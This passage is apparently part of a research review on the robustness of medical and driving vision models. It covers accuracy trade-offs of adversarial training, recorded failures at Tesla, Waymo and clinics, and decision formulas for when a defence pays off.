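Other medical studies have found that adversarial robustness comes with lower clean accuracy. In *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025), adversarial training cut the success rate of attacks by 58% but lowered clean accuracy by 12%. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* reports gains under attack of more than 60 points on chest X-rays, 73 on skin images and 46 on retinal scans, again with lower clean accuracy.

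### When several processing steps change an image

Before a scan reaches a model, a hospital's software may adjust its contrast, shrink it and compress it. *CoDA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how combinations of these steps affect four medical vision-language models. The models classified scans by matching them with written descriptions, without training on the task. The test used 200 images each of brain MRI, chest X-ray and abdominal CT, half of them showing disease.

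The attack can add uneven shading, as a scanner might; remap the brightness, as display software does; or shrink and compress the image, as happens during export. It searches for the settings and combination of these steps most likely to cause an error. The altered image must keep a structural similarity of at least 0.8 to the original, where 1 means identical. The table gives accuracy for two of the models.

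| Model and scan | Clean | Shading only | Display only | Export only | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMed-CLIP, MRI | 81.5 | 75.5 | 57.0 | 76.5 | 44.0 |
| BioMed-CLIP, X-ray | 64.0 | 61.0 | 33.0 | 60.5 | 24.5 |
| Rad-CLIP, MRI | 93.0 | 73.0 | 56.5 | 65.0 | 50.5 |
| Rad-CLIP, X-ray | 85.5 | 68.0 | 40.0 | 52.0 | 28.0 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that chained changes do more damage than single changes. Part of the difference comes from the search, because in the last column the attacker chooses the most damaging of seven options for each image, and those options include the single changes. Changes to the display settings alone caused most of the loss in all four rows. The CT results are weak evidence about useful models, because clean accuracy was only 50% to 57.5% and guessing would give 50%.

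Each step resembles routine processing, but these are worst-case results, so they don't show how often a hospital's software would produce a harmful combination by accident.

The researchers also recovered part of the models' lost accuracy by training a small added layer on clean images, in one version with a stronger model as a guide. But they tested this repair on attack images they had already saved, so an attacker who knew about it might find new ones that defeat it. Using another AI model to screen out altered scans looks even less promising, because the medical AI assistants they tested judged none of the altered images correctly.

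### Larger images and other hospitals

The best evidence that adversarial training can preserve accuracy on medical images comes from chest X-rays. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, trained ResNet-50 on about 191,000 X-rays of 256 by 256 pixels. Their method, dual batch normalisation, keeps separate normalisation settings for clean and attacked images. They found no significant difference in accuracy between the resulting model and a standard one.

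The test set had only 202 X-rays, which is too few to rule out a meaningful loss. The AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.794 for pneumonia and rose from 0.798 to 0.853 for an enlarged heart, but neither change was statistically significant. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the robust model performed similarly to the standard one overall but slightly worse on several conditions, including an enlarged heart.

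A hospital may also be unable to get both high clean accuracy and resistance to attack from this method. The method needs different settings for clean and attacked images to achieve these benefits, and a hospital doesn't know in advance which scans someone has altered.

Adversarial training also improved the maps showing which pixels most influenced a model's output. Six radiologists rated these maps from 0 (useless) to 5 (pointing clearly to the disease). For X-rays, the average rating was 0.57 for the standard model and 2.69 for the robust one. A better map could help a radiologist notice when a model is relying on the wrong part of the image, but the study didn't test whether better maps led to better diagnoses.

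Methods meant to address differences between hospitals have a mixed record on accuracy. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020), where "adversarial" does not refer to attacked images, a standard model had an AUC of 0.791 on new patients from the training dataset. The method that did best on an outside dataset had an AUC of 0.747 on the original dataset, about 0.04 lower than the standard model, but its AUC fell only to 0.739 on the outside one.

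Results for tissue slides are more encouraging. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) tested five pretrained models on slides scanned on several scanners. An extra training objective made the models' outputs more consistent between scanners and improved their prediction of changes in EGFR, a gene important in lung cancer. In *HERO* (2026), Kong, Radovich and Spetzler report that their own pathology model was more robust to changes of hospital, scanner and stain than the other models in their comparison. It performed about as well as the others on small image patches and ranked first on average across 39 clinical tasks using whole slides.

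Ignoring the scanner can improve accuracy because the scanner carries no information about the disease. Adversarial training, by contrast, discourages the model from using some patterns that help with diagnosis. But Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* that forcing a model to ignore too many differences between settings may also remove differences that matter for diagnosis, such as those between groups of patients.

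Even large pathology models lose accuracy on unfamiliar slides. Yajnik and colleagues grouped similar image patches and tested each model on a group it hadn't trained on. The average fall in AUC ranged from 0.02 on one dataset to 0.23 on another. In the latter, the usual training and test sets shared patients, which probably made the ordinary score too high. Increasing model size beyond about 600 million parameters didn't improve results further. These groups only imitate a change of hospital, so the result doesn't replace a test at a new site.

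### What a lost point means for 10,000 people

The clinical effect of an accuracy cost depends on which patients the additional errors affect. Sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom the model flags, is the counterpart of specificity, which covers people without it. If a share $\pi$ of the people tested have the disease, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\pi\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-\pi)\times\text{specificity}$$

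Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people for lung cancer and 1% of them have it. Losing one point of accuracy means 100 more errors. If those errors are all in healthy people, 100 more of them will have unnecessary follow-up tests, but if they are all in people with cancer, a model that used to find every cancer will find none.

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to people with and without cancer, so losing one point could mean either 2 more missed cancers or 198 more false alarms. A 10-point loss, about the size of the one on retinal scans, could mean 10 more missed cancers and 990 more false alarms if sensitivity and specificity fell equally.

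Han and colleagues' 2020 preprint gives real figures for CT images of possible lung tumours. The standard model had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 93.3%, while the adversarially trained one had 89.3% and 87.8%. Applying these to the same 10,000 people, with one image each, gives the following results:

| Result | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 85 | 89 |
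| Cancers missed | 15 | 11 |
| False alarms | 663 | 1,208 |
| Accuracy | 93.2% | 87.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 89.0% | 88.6% |

The robust model's accuracy is 5.4 points lower, but it finds about five more cancers, with about 116 more false alarms for each one. In a clinic where 10% of patients have cancer, it would find 47 more cancers and raise 495 more false alarms, or roughly ten for each additional cancer. A hospital might accept that trade for patients with symptoms but reject it when screening healthy people.

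The differences in sensitivity and specificity could be due to chance. They also depend on the threshold for reporting a tumour, which the researchers set separately for each model. The AUCs were almost identical, at 0.952 and 0.955, so a higher threshold might remove most of the robust model's additional false alarms, along with its advantage in finding cancers. To measure how robustness affects the number of false alarms in screening, a hospital should compare the two models at the same sensitivity on its own patients.

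## Which failures have occurred in vehicles and clinics

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments, but regulators' files and field studies record failures in use. Up to late 2026, these include crashes in glare, robotaxis in closed lanes and retinal photographs too poor to grade. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a criminal fooling the vision system of a car or a diagnostic tool.

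Assigning a failure to a threat model requires knowing what was unusual about the images and whether the vision model was at fault. A perception error is a mistake about the scene, whereas a planning error is a bad driving decision made despite accurate information about the scene. A more robust vision model would not have prevented a planning error.

### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

The largest official investigation of image degradation concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to stay ready to take over. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall, and widened it from about 2.4 million vehicles to 3.2 million. It now covers nine crashes, in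 which one person died and another was injured.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in which both the vision model and the safeguard meant to cover for it failed. Tesla's FSD relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated and warn the driver. In the crashes the agency reviewed, this software missed common conditions such as glare or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed additional crashes in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

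Tesla began improving the warning software on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know in March when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

NHTSA was still gathering evidence in the summer. In a July 2 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asked how far away FSD can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare. It also asked for everything related to a Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight of the questions, including that one. As of early December, there is no sign that the agency has closed the investigation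 or that Tesla has issued a recall over it.

Nine crashes in 3.2 million vehicles can't be converted into a crash rate per mile, because nobody outside Tesla knows how far these cars have driven on FSD in poor visibility. The count is probably too low, because Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently. Attentive drivers also presumably prevented some crashes that the system would have caused on its own.

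### Crashes with no public explanation

Other Tesla cases are harder to classify, because a car that runs a red light may have failed to detect it or may have detected it and not stopped. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes a separate investigation of 2.88 million vehicles, prompted by more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes.

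Missing data make it harder to tell whether a vision failure caused a crash. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes a crash that killed a man. Tesla's report confirms that driver assistance was on, but the public version is redacted. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe the same problem in three more fatal crashes. Knowing that driver assistance was on doesn't establish that it caused a crash, let alone that the vision model did.

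The public record also contains little about harm from false alarms, which matters because some defences add false detections. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA ended the investigation in July because the demonstrated hazard was low. This is some evidence that unnecessary braking has done less damage than missed vehicles, although the braking may not have come from a vision error.

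### When robotaxis met something unusual

The best-documented perception failure dates from 2018, when an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Tracking, which helped cars recover from missed stop signs in simulation, failed here because the software discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed. It therefore could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians away from crossings. The board blamed the crash mainly on the safety driver, who was looking at her phone, but the software also clearly failed in a scene its designers had not prepared for.

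Waymo runs the largest US robotaxi service, with cars that use cameras, LiDAR and radar. Its recalls are mostly software updates to cars it owns, and the recall filings contain more detail than Tesla's redacted reports.

| Recall | Vehicles | What happened | Stage that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024, towed truck | 444 | Cars misjudged where a pickup towed at an angle would go | Prediction |
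| December 2025, school buses | 3,067 | Cars stopped for a bus, then drove on too early | Prediction and planning |
| May 2026, flooded roads | 3,791 | A car detected deep water and drove on slowly | Planning |
| July 2026, freeway construction | 3,871 | Cars entered construction zones at speed | Perception, planning or both |
| November 2026, closed lanes | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | Perception, planning or both |
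| November 2026, police signals | 4,488 | Cars failed to stay stopped for hand signals | Unclear |

In the 2024 case, two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup within minutes of each other. The crashes show how one unusual object can cause the same error across a fleet, even without an attacker.

In the flood recall, an unoccupied Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep but only slowed down, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The failure was therefore in the car's response to the hazard rather than its recognition of it. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from faster roads with a high risk of flooding, using weather-based controls and map changes.

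The school-bus failure came from a software update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that a new method of predicting what other road users would do led cars to determine that they were blocking the bus and to move out of its way while its stop arm was still out. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and finished installing a fix on November 17, 2025. But The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the agency reopened the matter in November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix was installed. These recall files give the manufacturer's own account of the cause, and this one may have been incomplete.

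The construction-zone failures come closest to a distribution shift. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 entries into such zones. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp, and on a single day in May, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones. Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Only the first is a perception error, and the report doesn't specify how many of the 13 entries involved it.

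The June remedy improved recognition, changed the priorities and added ways to identify planned roadworks in advance, but incidents continued. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, counts at least eight more between October 1 and November 6, and another three a few days after a further update.

California then barred Waymo from its freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the state's DMV cited three cars that entered construction zones and one that tried to get past a police car slowing traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) places the two recalls within days of the ban, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway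 Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) also links them to incidents on the road.

Accounts differ even on the number of vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488, while an earlier report gave 3,871. The lower figure matches the one in the July recall, so it may have come from the wrong filing.

Tesla's small robotaxi fleet is also the subject of its first petition. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) covers about 1,000 vehicles and four reports, none involving a crash. The cause of the speeding could be a sign the system failed to read, an outdated map or a planning rule.

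### Retinal screening in Thailand

The best account of image quality in a medical deployment is *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020). It studies a Google system that checks photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease. The researchers visited 11 clinics in Thailand where nurses took the photographs. Before the system was introduced, the clinics sent the photographs to specialists, who could take weeks to reply.

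The system had performed well on good images, and its developers made it reject poor ones instead of giving an unreliable result. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Only two of the clinics had a room they could darken properly, and in a bright room the pupil shrinks and lets in less light. Nurses sometimes thought a rejected photograph was clear enough to judge, but the study's rules required them to refer the patient to a specialist, who might be far away. Slow internet connections also delayed results.

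If the clinics took one photograph of each eye, a 21% rejection rate could affect from 21% of patients, if both eyes always failed together, to 42%, if only one ever did. These rejections harm patients through unnecessary travel, which leads some to give up on screening, rather than through wrong diagnoses. An accuracy score computed only on gradable images would reflect neither the rejections nor this harm.

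Darker rooms, better cameras or a rule allowing nurses to overrule some rejections might help more than a robust model. A later trial in Thailand's national screening programme suggests that the model was sound. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022), the model was 94.7% accurate on 7,651 patients, with 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity.

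### Medical recalls and changes after release

Official reports on medical AI rarely contain this much detail. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices authorised by the FDA. Sixty accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A measurement error might come from an unfamiliar scanner or an ordinary programming mistake, so the category doesn't show which threat model applies.

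In *More than algorithms* (2023), Lyell and colleagues analysed 266 adverse-event reports to the FDA about machine-learning medical devices. Problems with input data, such as images, contributed to 82% of the events. Problems with how people used a device made up 7% but were about four times as likely to cause harm. These reports fit a concern about corruptions and unfamiliar data better than one about attackers, although "input data" also covers equipment that fails to record anything usable.

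*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) found 943 reports for a set of 823 devices. Nearly all the reports were about a handful of products, including a blood glucose monitor. The scarcity of reports about most imaging software does not prove that the software is safe, because a radiologist who overrules a wrong output has little reason to file a report, and one who accepts it may never learn of the error.

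Studies that follow a model over time can reveal failures that these reports miss. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial model on three years of mammograms from a British screening programme. At the preset threshold, the model would have called back 21,929 of 45,444 women (48.3%) for further tests. Adjusting the threshold to the site lowered this to 13.0%, while the existing service called back about 5%. A software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled the model's callback rate, and the researchers had to set a separate threshold for each software version.

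The model played no part in these women's care, so this was a near miss found by researchers. But the equipment change was real, and hospitals routinely make such changes. Not every change does damage. Kore and colleagues (2024) found that a chest X-ray model's performance barely changed when COVID-19 altered the patient population, and concluded that hospitals should monitor the images as well as the accuracy.

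### Crimes, demonstrations and pranks

Researchers have fooled commercial cars with stickers on the road and tape on speed-limit signs, but these were demonstrations. In medicine, *CT-GAN* altered saved scans and, with a hospital's permission, also intercepted scans on their way from the scanner, using a small device secretly connected to the hospital's network. This shows that an outsider could gain the necessary access, but no patient was a target.

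In the best-known deliberate interference with robotaxis, activists in San Francisco protested against Waymo and Cruise cars in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, which made the cars stop until somebody removed the cones. The activists exploited the way the software responds to what it senses, but the cones were real objects in a place where they shouldn't have been, and stopping was a reasonable response. A model trained to resist small perturbations would still have detected them. People have also burned robotaxis, but those attacks had nothing to do with vision.

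Criminals have attacked vision systems where there was money to make. MITRE, a US research organisation that collects cases of attacks on AI, describes two people in China who fed manipulated video to a government tax service's face-recognition check. They used the access to issue fraudulent invoices and collected $77 million. Criminals also frequently target hospitals with ransomware, locking files and demanding payment, which is easier than altering a scan and a clearer way to profit. This fits Gilmer and colleagues' argument that attackers choose the easiest route.

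### Why the absence of attacks is weak evidence

Investigators know how to find evidence that weather contributed to a failure. A crash in low sun usually has a recorded time and place, and often video. Attacks can be harder to detect. Somebody can remove an adversarial patch before the police arrive, and nobody can see a faint perturbation in a scan unless the hospital has kept the original. An altered sign that causes no crash may never be reported.

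Suppose attackers cause a share $s$ of failures, and investigators recognise an attack with probability $r$. If they examine $n$ independent failures, the chance that they recognise no attacks is

$$(1-sr)^n$$

If investigators examined 30 failures, could recognise every attack and found none, they could conclude with 95% confidence that attackers cause less than about 10% of failures. If they recognise only one attack in ten, that limit rises to 95%, which rules out almost nothing. The real files are even weaker evidence, because regulators chose many of them for a natural cause such as glare, and the failures often come in clusters.

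Companies may also leave important facts out of their incident reports. In October 2023, another driver's car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped and then dragged her about six metres while pulling over. Its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty because its early reports to NHTSA had not mentioned the dragging. Because a company can omit something this visible, a report that doesn't mention tampering is weak evidence that none occurred.

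A lack of past attacks also does not limit what attackers will do next. Waymo's recalls covered ten times as many vehicles in November 2026 as in February 2024, and a larger fleet is a more attractive target. A published tool could also make attacks much easier.

The record therefore doesn't rule out attacks, but it isn't evidence that they are common. People who would put attacks first still need to identify a specific attacker with a motive and a practical route. Crashes, rejected patients and unstable callback rates support putting corruption and distribution shift first, but these cases don't show that retraining the vision model was the best remedy. Several of Waymo's failures came after the car had correctly detected the hazard, and in Thailand a curtain might have helped. On the present record, I would give the most weight to the case for starting from hazards, since it covers failures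 in planning, warnings and clinical procedure as well as in the model.

### What better reports would contain

Crash counts are hard to interpret without mileage. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, along with the software version, the warnings given and the video for each crash. If every manufacturer routinely supplied this data, with mileage broken down by visibility, regulators could estimate how much glare or fog raises the crash rate. Manufacturers should also report whether the system detected the relevant object, for how long, and how the planner responded. Without those details, nobody outside the company can tell a perception error from a planning error.

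For medical devices, a useful report would list the scanner, its software version, the model's version and threshold, and the number of images processed and rejected. Hospitals should keep the original image with a digital signature so that an investigator can check for tampering and rerun the model. Both kinds of report need a field for suspected interference with three possible answers: found, looked for and not found, or not examined, because at present a blank could mean either of the last two.

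## When a robustness intervention repays its accuracy cost

Better incident reports would show how often attackers, bad weather or new equipment affect a system's images. To decide whether a less accurate model is justified, a developer would still have to compare that rate with the break-even frequency, the share of affected images at which an intervention prevents as much harm as it causes.

Let $p$ be the share of affected inputs, $c$ the accuracy cost on ordinary inputs and $g$ the accuracy gained on affected ones. Suppose an error on an affected input does $k$ times as much harm as an error on an ordinary one. Averaged over all inputs, the intervention adds $(1-p)c$ of harm and prevents $pkg$. It therefore pays when

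$$pkg>(1-p)c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{c}{c+kg}$$

For example, a defence might lower accuracy by 2 percentage points on ordinary images and raise it by 18 on foggy ones. With $k=1$, the break-even frequency is 2/20, or 10%. Among 1,000 images, 100 of them foggy, the defence would prevent 18 errors on the foggy images and cause 18 on the other 900.

In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) derived the same rule for attacks with $k=1$. They applied it to two published sets of CIFAR-10 results and got break-even frequencies of about 17% and 10%. The second set included one adversarial training method at several strengths. A mild setting was best when attackers altered between 10% and 30% of images, and a stronger one was best above 30%. So how often attacks occur affects how strongly to defend a model as well as whether to defend it.

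### Five worked cases

The table applies the formula to adversarial training, using the medical results from *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* and the ImageNet averages from *VanillaBench*. The last three columns give the break-even frequency.

| Images | $c$ | $g$ | $k=1$ | $k=10$ | $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, corrupted | 12.47 | 20.89 | 37% | 5.6% | 0.59% |
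| Retinal scans, corrupted | 10.30 | 33.18 | 24% | 3.0% | 0.31% |
| Tissue slides, under attack | 12.47 | 57.45 | 18% | 2.1% | 0.22% |
| Retinal scans, under attack | 10.30 | 59.00 | 15% | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| ImageNet, under attack | 8.5 | 46.7 | 15% | 1.8% | 0.18% |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates for any product. The medical rows use balanced accuracy on tiny images, and the ImageNet row is based on the assumption that a standard model gets almost nothing right under attack. In the corruption rows, $p$ includes only images degraded about as badly as those in the benchmark.

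For corruptions, $k$ is probably close to 1, because missing a tumour does the same harm whether or not the slide was blurred. $k$ could be lower if a pathologist notices the blur and distrusts the model. With $k=0.5$, the break-even frequency for corrupted tissue slides rises from 37% to 54%.

For attacks, $k$ depends on what the attacker wants. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) gives the example of a loan approved in error. An ordinary borrower may return the money, while a thief may already have moved it abroad, so the losses can differ by orders of magnitude. Someone who alters a stop sign can choose the most dangerous junction. But when a clinic alters photographs of moles to collect fees, each error may do less harm than an ordinary missed melanoma, which would put $k$ below 1.

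The formula also gives the largest accuracy loss that an intervention can justify, $pkg/(1-p)$. If attackers alter 1% of images and $k=1$, the ImageNet gain justifies a loss of only 0.47 points. Raff and colleagues start with a standard model that is 95% accurate and find that, with 1% of inputs under attack, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate, a loss of at most 0.95 points. Their limit is higher because they assume that no attack on the robust model succeeds. Even so, they advise most companies against building robust models.

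### When attacks often fail

The attack rows are for an attacker who nearly always succeeds against the standard model. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with incomplete knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time. At that rate, a standard ImageNet model with 81.6% clean accuracy would get about 54% of attacked images right. A robust model that resisted these attacks completely would keep its clean accuracy of 73%. The gain would fall from 47 points to 19, and the break-even frequency at $k=1$ would double to 31%.

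If attacks succeeded only about 7% of the time, as the copied stop-sign attacks did on commercial cars, the standard model would classify 76% of attacked images correctly. That is more than the robust model gets right on clean images, so the standard model would be more accurate however often attacks occurred. The 7% figure comes from a different task, but it illustrates why a developer should measure $g$ against attacks that somebody could plausibly carry out.

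The standard model may also already resist some attacks. On mammograms, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found that for most attack strengths, ordinary adversarial training beat the standard model by 5 points or less. At $k=1$, 17% of mammograms would have to be under attack for a 5-point gain to make up for even a one-point loss in clean accuracy.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

So far $p$ has been a fixed number, as it is for fog. Attackers can stop when an attack no longer pays, and Samsinger and colleagues model this as a game. Suppose an attack costs $o$ to prepare, earns $w$ if it succeeds and brings a penalty $f$ if it fails. It pays when its success rate is above

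$$\frac{o+f}{w+f}$$

An attacker who spends 100 on preparation, gains 1,000 from a successful attack and loses 2,000 from a failed one needs a success rate above 70% to profit. The standard ImageNet model is worth attacking on these terms, but the average robust model is not, because attacks on it succeed on only about 53% of images.

The formula underestimates the value of a defence that deters every attack, because the images that attackers would have altered are left unaltered. On ImageNet with $k=1$, this lowers the break-even frequency from 15% to 10%. This threshold applies to the attack rate without the defence, which the developer can no longer observe. A developer who sees no attacks may remove the defence, and the attackers may then return.

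In the game's mixed equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, attackers alter exactly the break-even share of inputs. *Securing Infrastructure Facilities* (2018) has a similar result for physical targets. In equilibrium, attackers hit no facility more often than the rate at which protecting it becomes worthwhile. If they did, the defender would always protect it, and attackers would do better not to attack.

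Samsinger and colleagues doubt that real attackers and defenders would settle into this balance, because a small change on either side upsets it. They expect penalties to be negligible in practice, so that attackers alter every input they can reach. Defenders would then need to estimate the share of inputs within an attacker's reach, which Samsinger and colleagues think could be as low as 1%. That share should be easier to estimate than anyone's intentions. A hospital can count the scans that arrive from outside, and an insurer can count the photographs from clinics that profit from a particular answer.

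Attackers may also switch to a method the defence doesn't cover. If the switch halves the ImageNet gain, the break-even frequency rises from 15% to 27%. Worst-case training can also be too cautious when attackers want something more specific than an error. In *Adversaries With Incentives* (2024), an adversarially trained model got 45.5% of inputs right when the attacker wanted any wrong answer, and 59.8% against the hardest of the attackers with a single target. Training against attackers' likely goals might therefore give similar protection with less loss of accuracy.

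### Errors that arrive together

Thousands of cars with the same software may fail together. This lowers the break-even frequency only if simultaneous errors do more harm than separate ones, for instance because a city runs out of ambulances. The expected number of errors is the same either way. If 1,000 errors at once do as much harm as 5,000 separate ones, $k$ rises from 1 to 5 and the ImageNet break-even frequency falls from 15% to 3.5%.

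The extra errors caused by a defence can cluster too. If the defended model can't read one design of speed-limit sign, every car in the fleet will misread it. If those errors also do five times as much harm, both $c$ and $g$ must be multiplied by five, and the break-even frequency returns to 15%.

A manufacturer might still choose a defence that loses on average, just as people insure their houses. Niklas Bunzel makes this comparison in *VanillaBench* and suggests that a 2-point accuracy gap may be an acceptable premium, while a 10-point gap may make a model unusable. He doesn't combine clean and robust accuracy into one score, because any such score hides information. The break-even formula also hides information, so it is worth calculating for several values of $k$.

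### Errors that matter more than others

The accuracy cost should also reflect which errors a defence adds. In Han and colleagues' lung tumour experiment, adversarial training raised sensitivity by 4.7 points and lowered specificity by 5.5. If 1% of patients have cancer and a missed cancer does $w$ times as much harm as a false alarm, the weighted cost in points is

$$c_w=0.99\times5.5-0.01\times4.7\,w$$

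This cost is 5.4 points when $w=1$ and 3.1 when $w=50$. It is negative when $w$ exceeds about 116, which makes the robust model the better choice even if nobody ever attacks it. The differences between the two models may be due to chance, but the example shows that the weights can reverse the sign of the accuracy cost, which no estimate of $p$ would reveal.

The gain also needs to be weighted by harm. A sign reader that recovers many foggy parking signs but few foggy stop signs has a high $g$ but prevents little harm.

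### A cheaper way to get the same gain

An intervention that beats the standard model may still be worse than an alternative that sacrifices less clean accuracy. On ImageNet, training a ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points and raised accuracy on corrupted images by 10.2, so the gain outweighs the loss once 2% of images are corrupted, or 4% if the noise corruptions are excluded. AugMix improved both scores, so it would help at any corruption frequency. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 did worse than the standard model on both clean and corrupted images, so it would not help with corruptions at any frequency.

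We can compare two interventions by how much more accuracy one loses on clean images than the other, and how much more it gains on corrupted ones. Suppose augmentation loses one point on clean retinal scans and gains 25 of the 33 points that adversarial training gained on corrupted ones. Adversarial training then loses 9.3 more points than augmentation and gains 8.2 more, so it breaks even with augmentation when 53% of scans are corrupted, compared with 24% when the alternative is no intervention.

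Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate the break-even point properly. Di Salvo and colleagues found that augmentation raised AUC on corruptions not used in training by 4.5 points for retinal scans and 3.2 for tissue slides, but they didn't report its effect on clean images. Starting with a better model also leaves less to gain. In *MoPET* (2026), large pretrained models adapted to medical images lost a median of roughly 8 points under the same benchmark's corruptions. If adversarial training lowered such a model's accuracy on clean images by 10.3 points and recovered all 8 points on corrupted ones, 56% of images would still have to be corrupted for the training to break even.

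An intervention that takes little effort can still greatly reduce accuracy. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (Medeiros, 2026) tested a common technique that averages a model's answers over several altered copies of each image. It lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 31.6 points on pathology images but raised it by 1.6 points on skin images. The comparison should also include the extra computing for each image. If that computing is as undesirable as $m$ points of ordinary error, the break-even frequency becomes $(c+m)/(c+kg)$.

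For attacks, it may be easier to reduce $p$. Raff and colleagues suggest restricting who can submit images and retraining the model regularly so that old attacks stop working. If measures like these cut the share of attacked images from 20% to 2%, the ImageNet defence would no longer be worth its loss of accuracy at $k=1$.

### Choosing when the frequency is unknown

Attacks are harder to count than a hospital's blurred scans, but an audit can set an upper limit on how often they succeed. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of predictions against careful labels. If a sign reader makes 8 errors on 1,000 sampled images, its developer can be 95% confident that successful attacks affect less than about 1.4% of images, without knowing which errors attacks caused. That limit would rule out the ImageNet defence at $k=1$, where the break-even frequency is 15%, but would not settle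 the question at $k=100$, where it is 0.18%.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes two rules for people who can list the possibilities but can't credibly assign them probabilities. One is maximin, which chooses the option with the best worst case. A developer who believes that $p$ lies between zero and some upper limit would then install the robust model whenever that limit is above the break-even frequency. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) calls maximin "intentionally ultra-conservative", and here the rule takes no account of the accuracy the robust model loses if there are no attacks.

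Minimax regret does take account of it. Regret is the extra harm an option causes compared with the best option for the true frequency, and the rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The robust model's largest regret is $c$, when $p=0$. The standard model's is $p_{\max}kg-(1-p_{\max})c$, when $p$ is at its upper limit $p_{\max}$. The robust model therefore wins when

$$p_{\max}>\frac{2c}{c+kg}$$

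which is twice the break-even frequency. Suppose $k=100$ and the ImageNet developer thinks attackers alter at most 0.3% of images. Maximin favours the robust model, because 0.3% is above 0.18%. Minimax regret favours the standard one, because 0.3% is below 0.36%.

The developer could also use both models. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that, with two options and real uncertainty about which is better, the minimax-regret choice is always a random split between them, if one is possible. In this example, the robust model would process about 39% of images, and the largest regret would fall from 5.5 to 3.4 points of ordinary error. Splitting a fleet this way would also make it less likely that every car fails at once. A hospital, though, might find it hard to justify using different models for similar patients.

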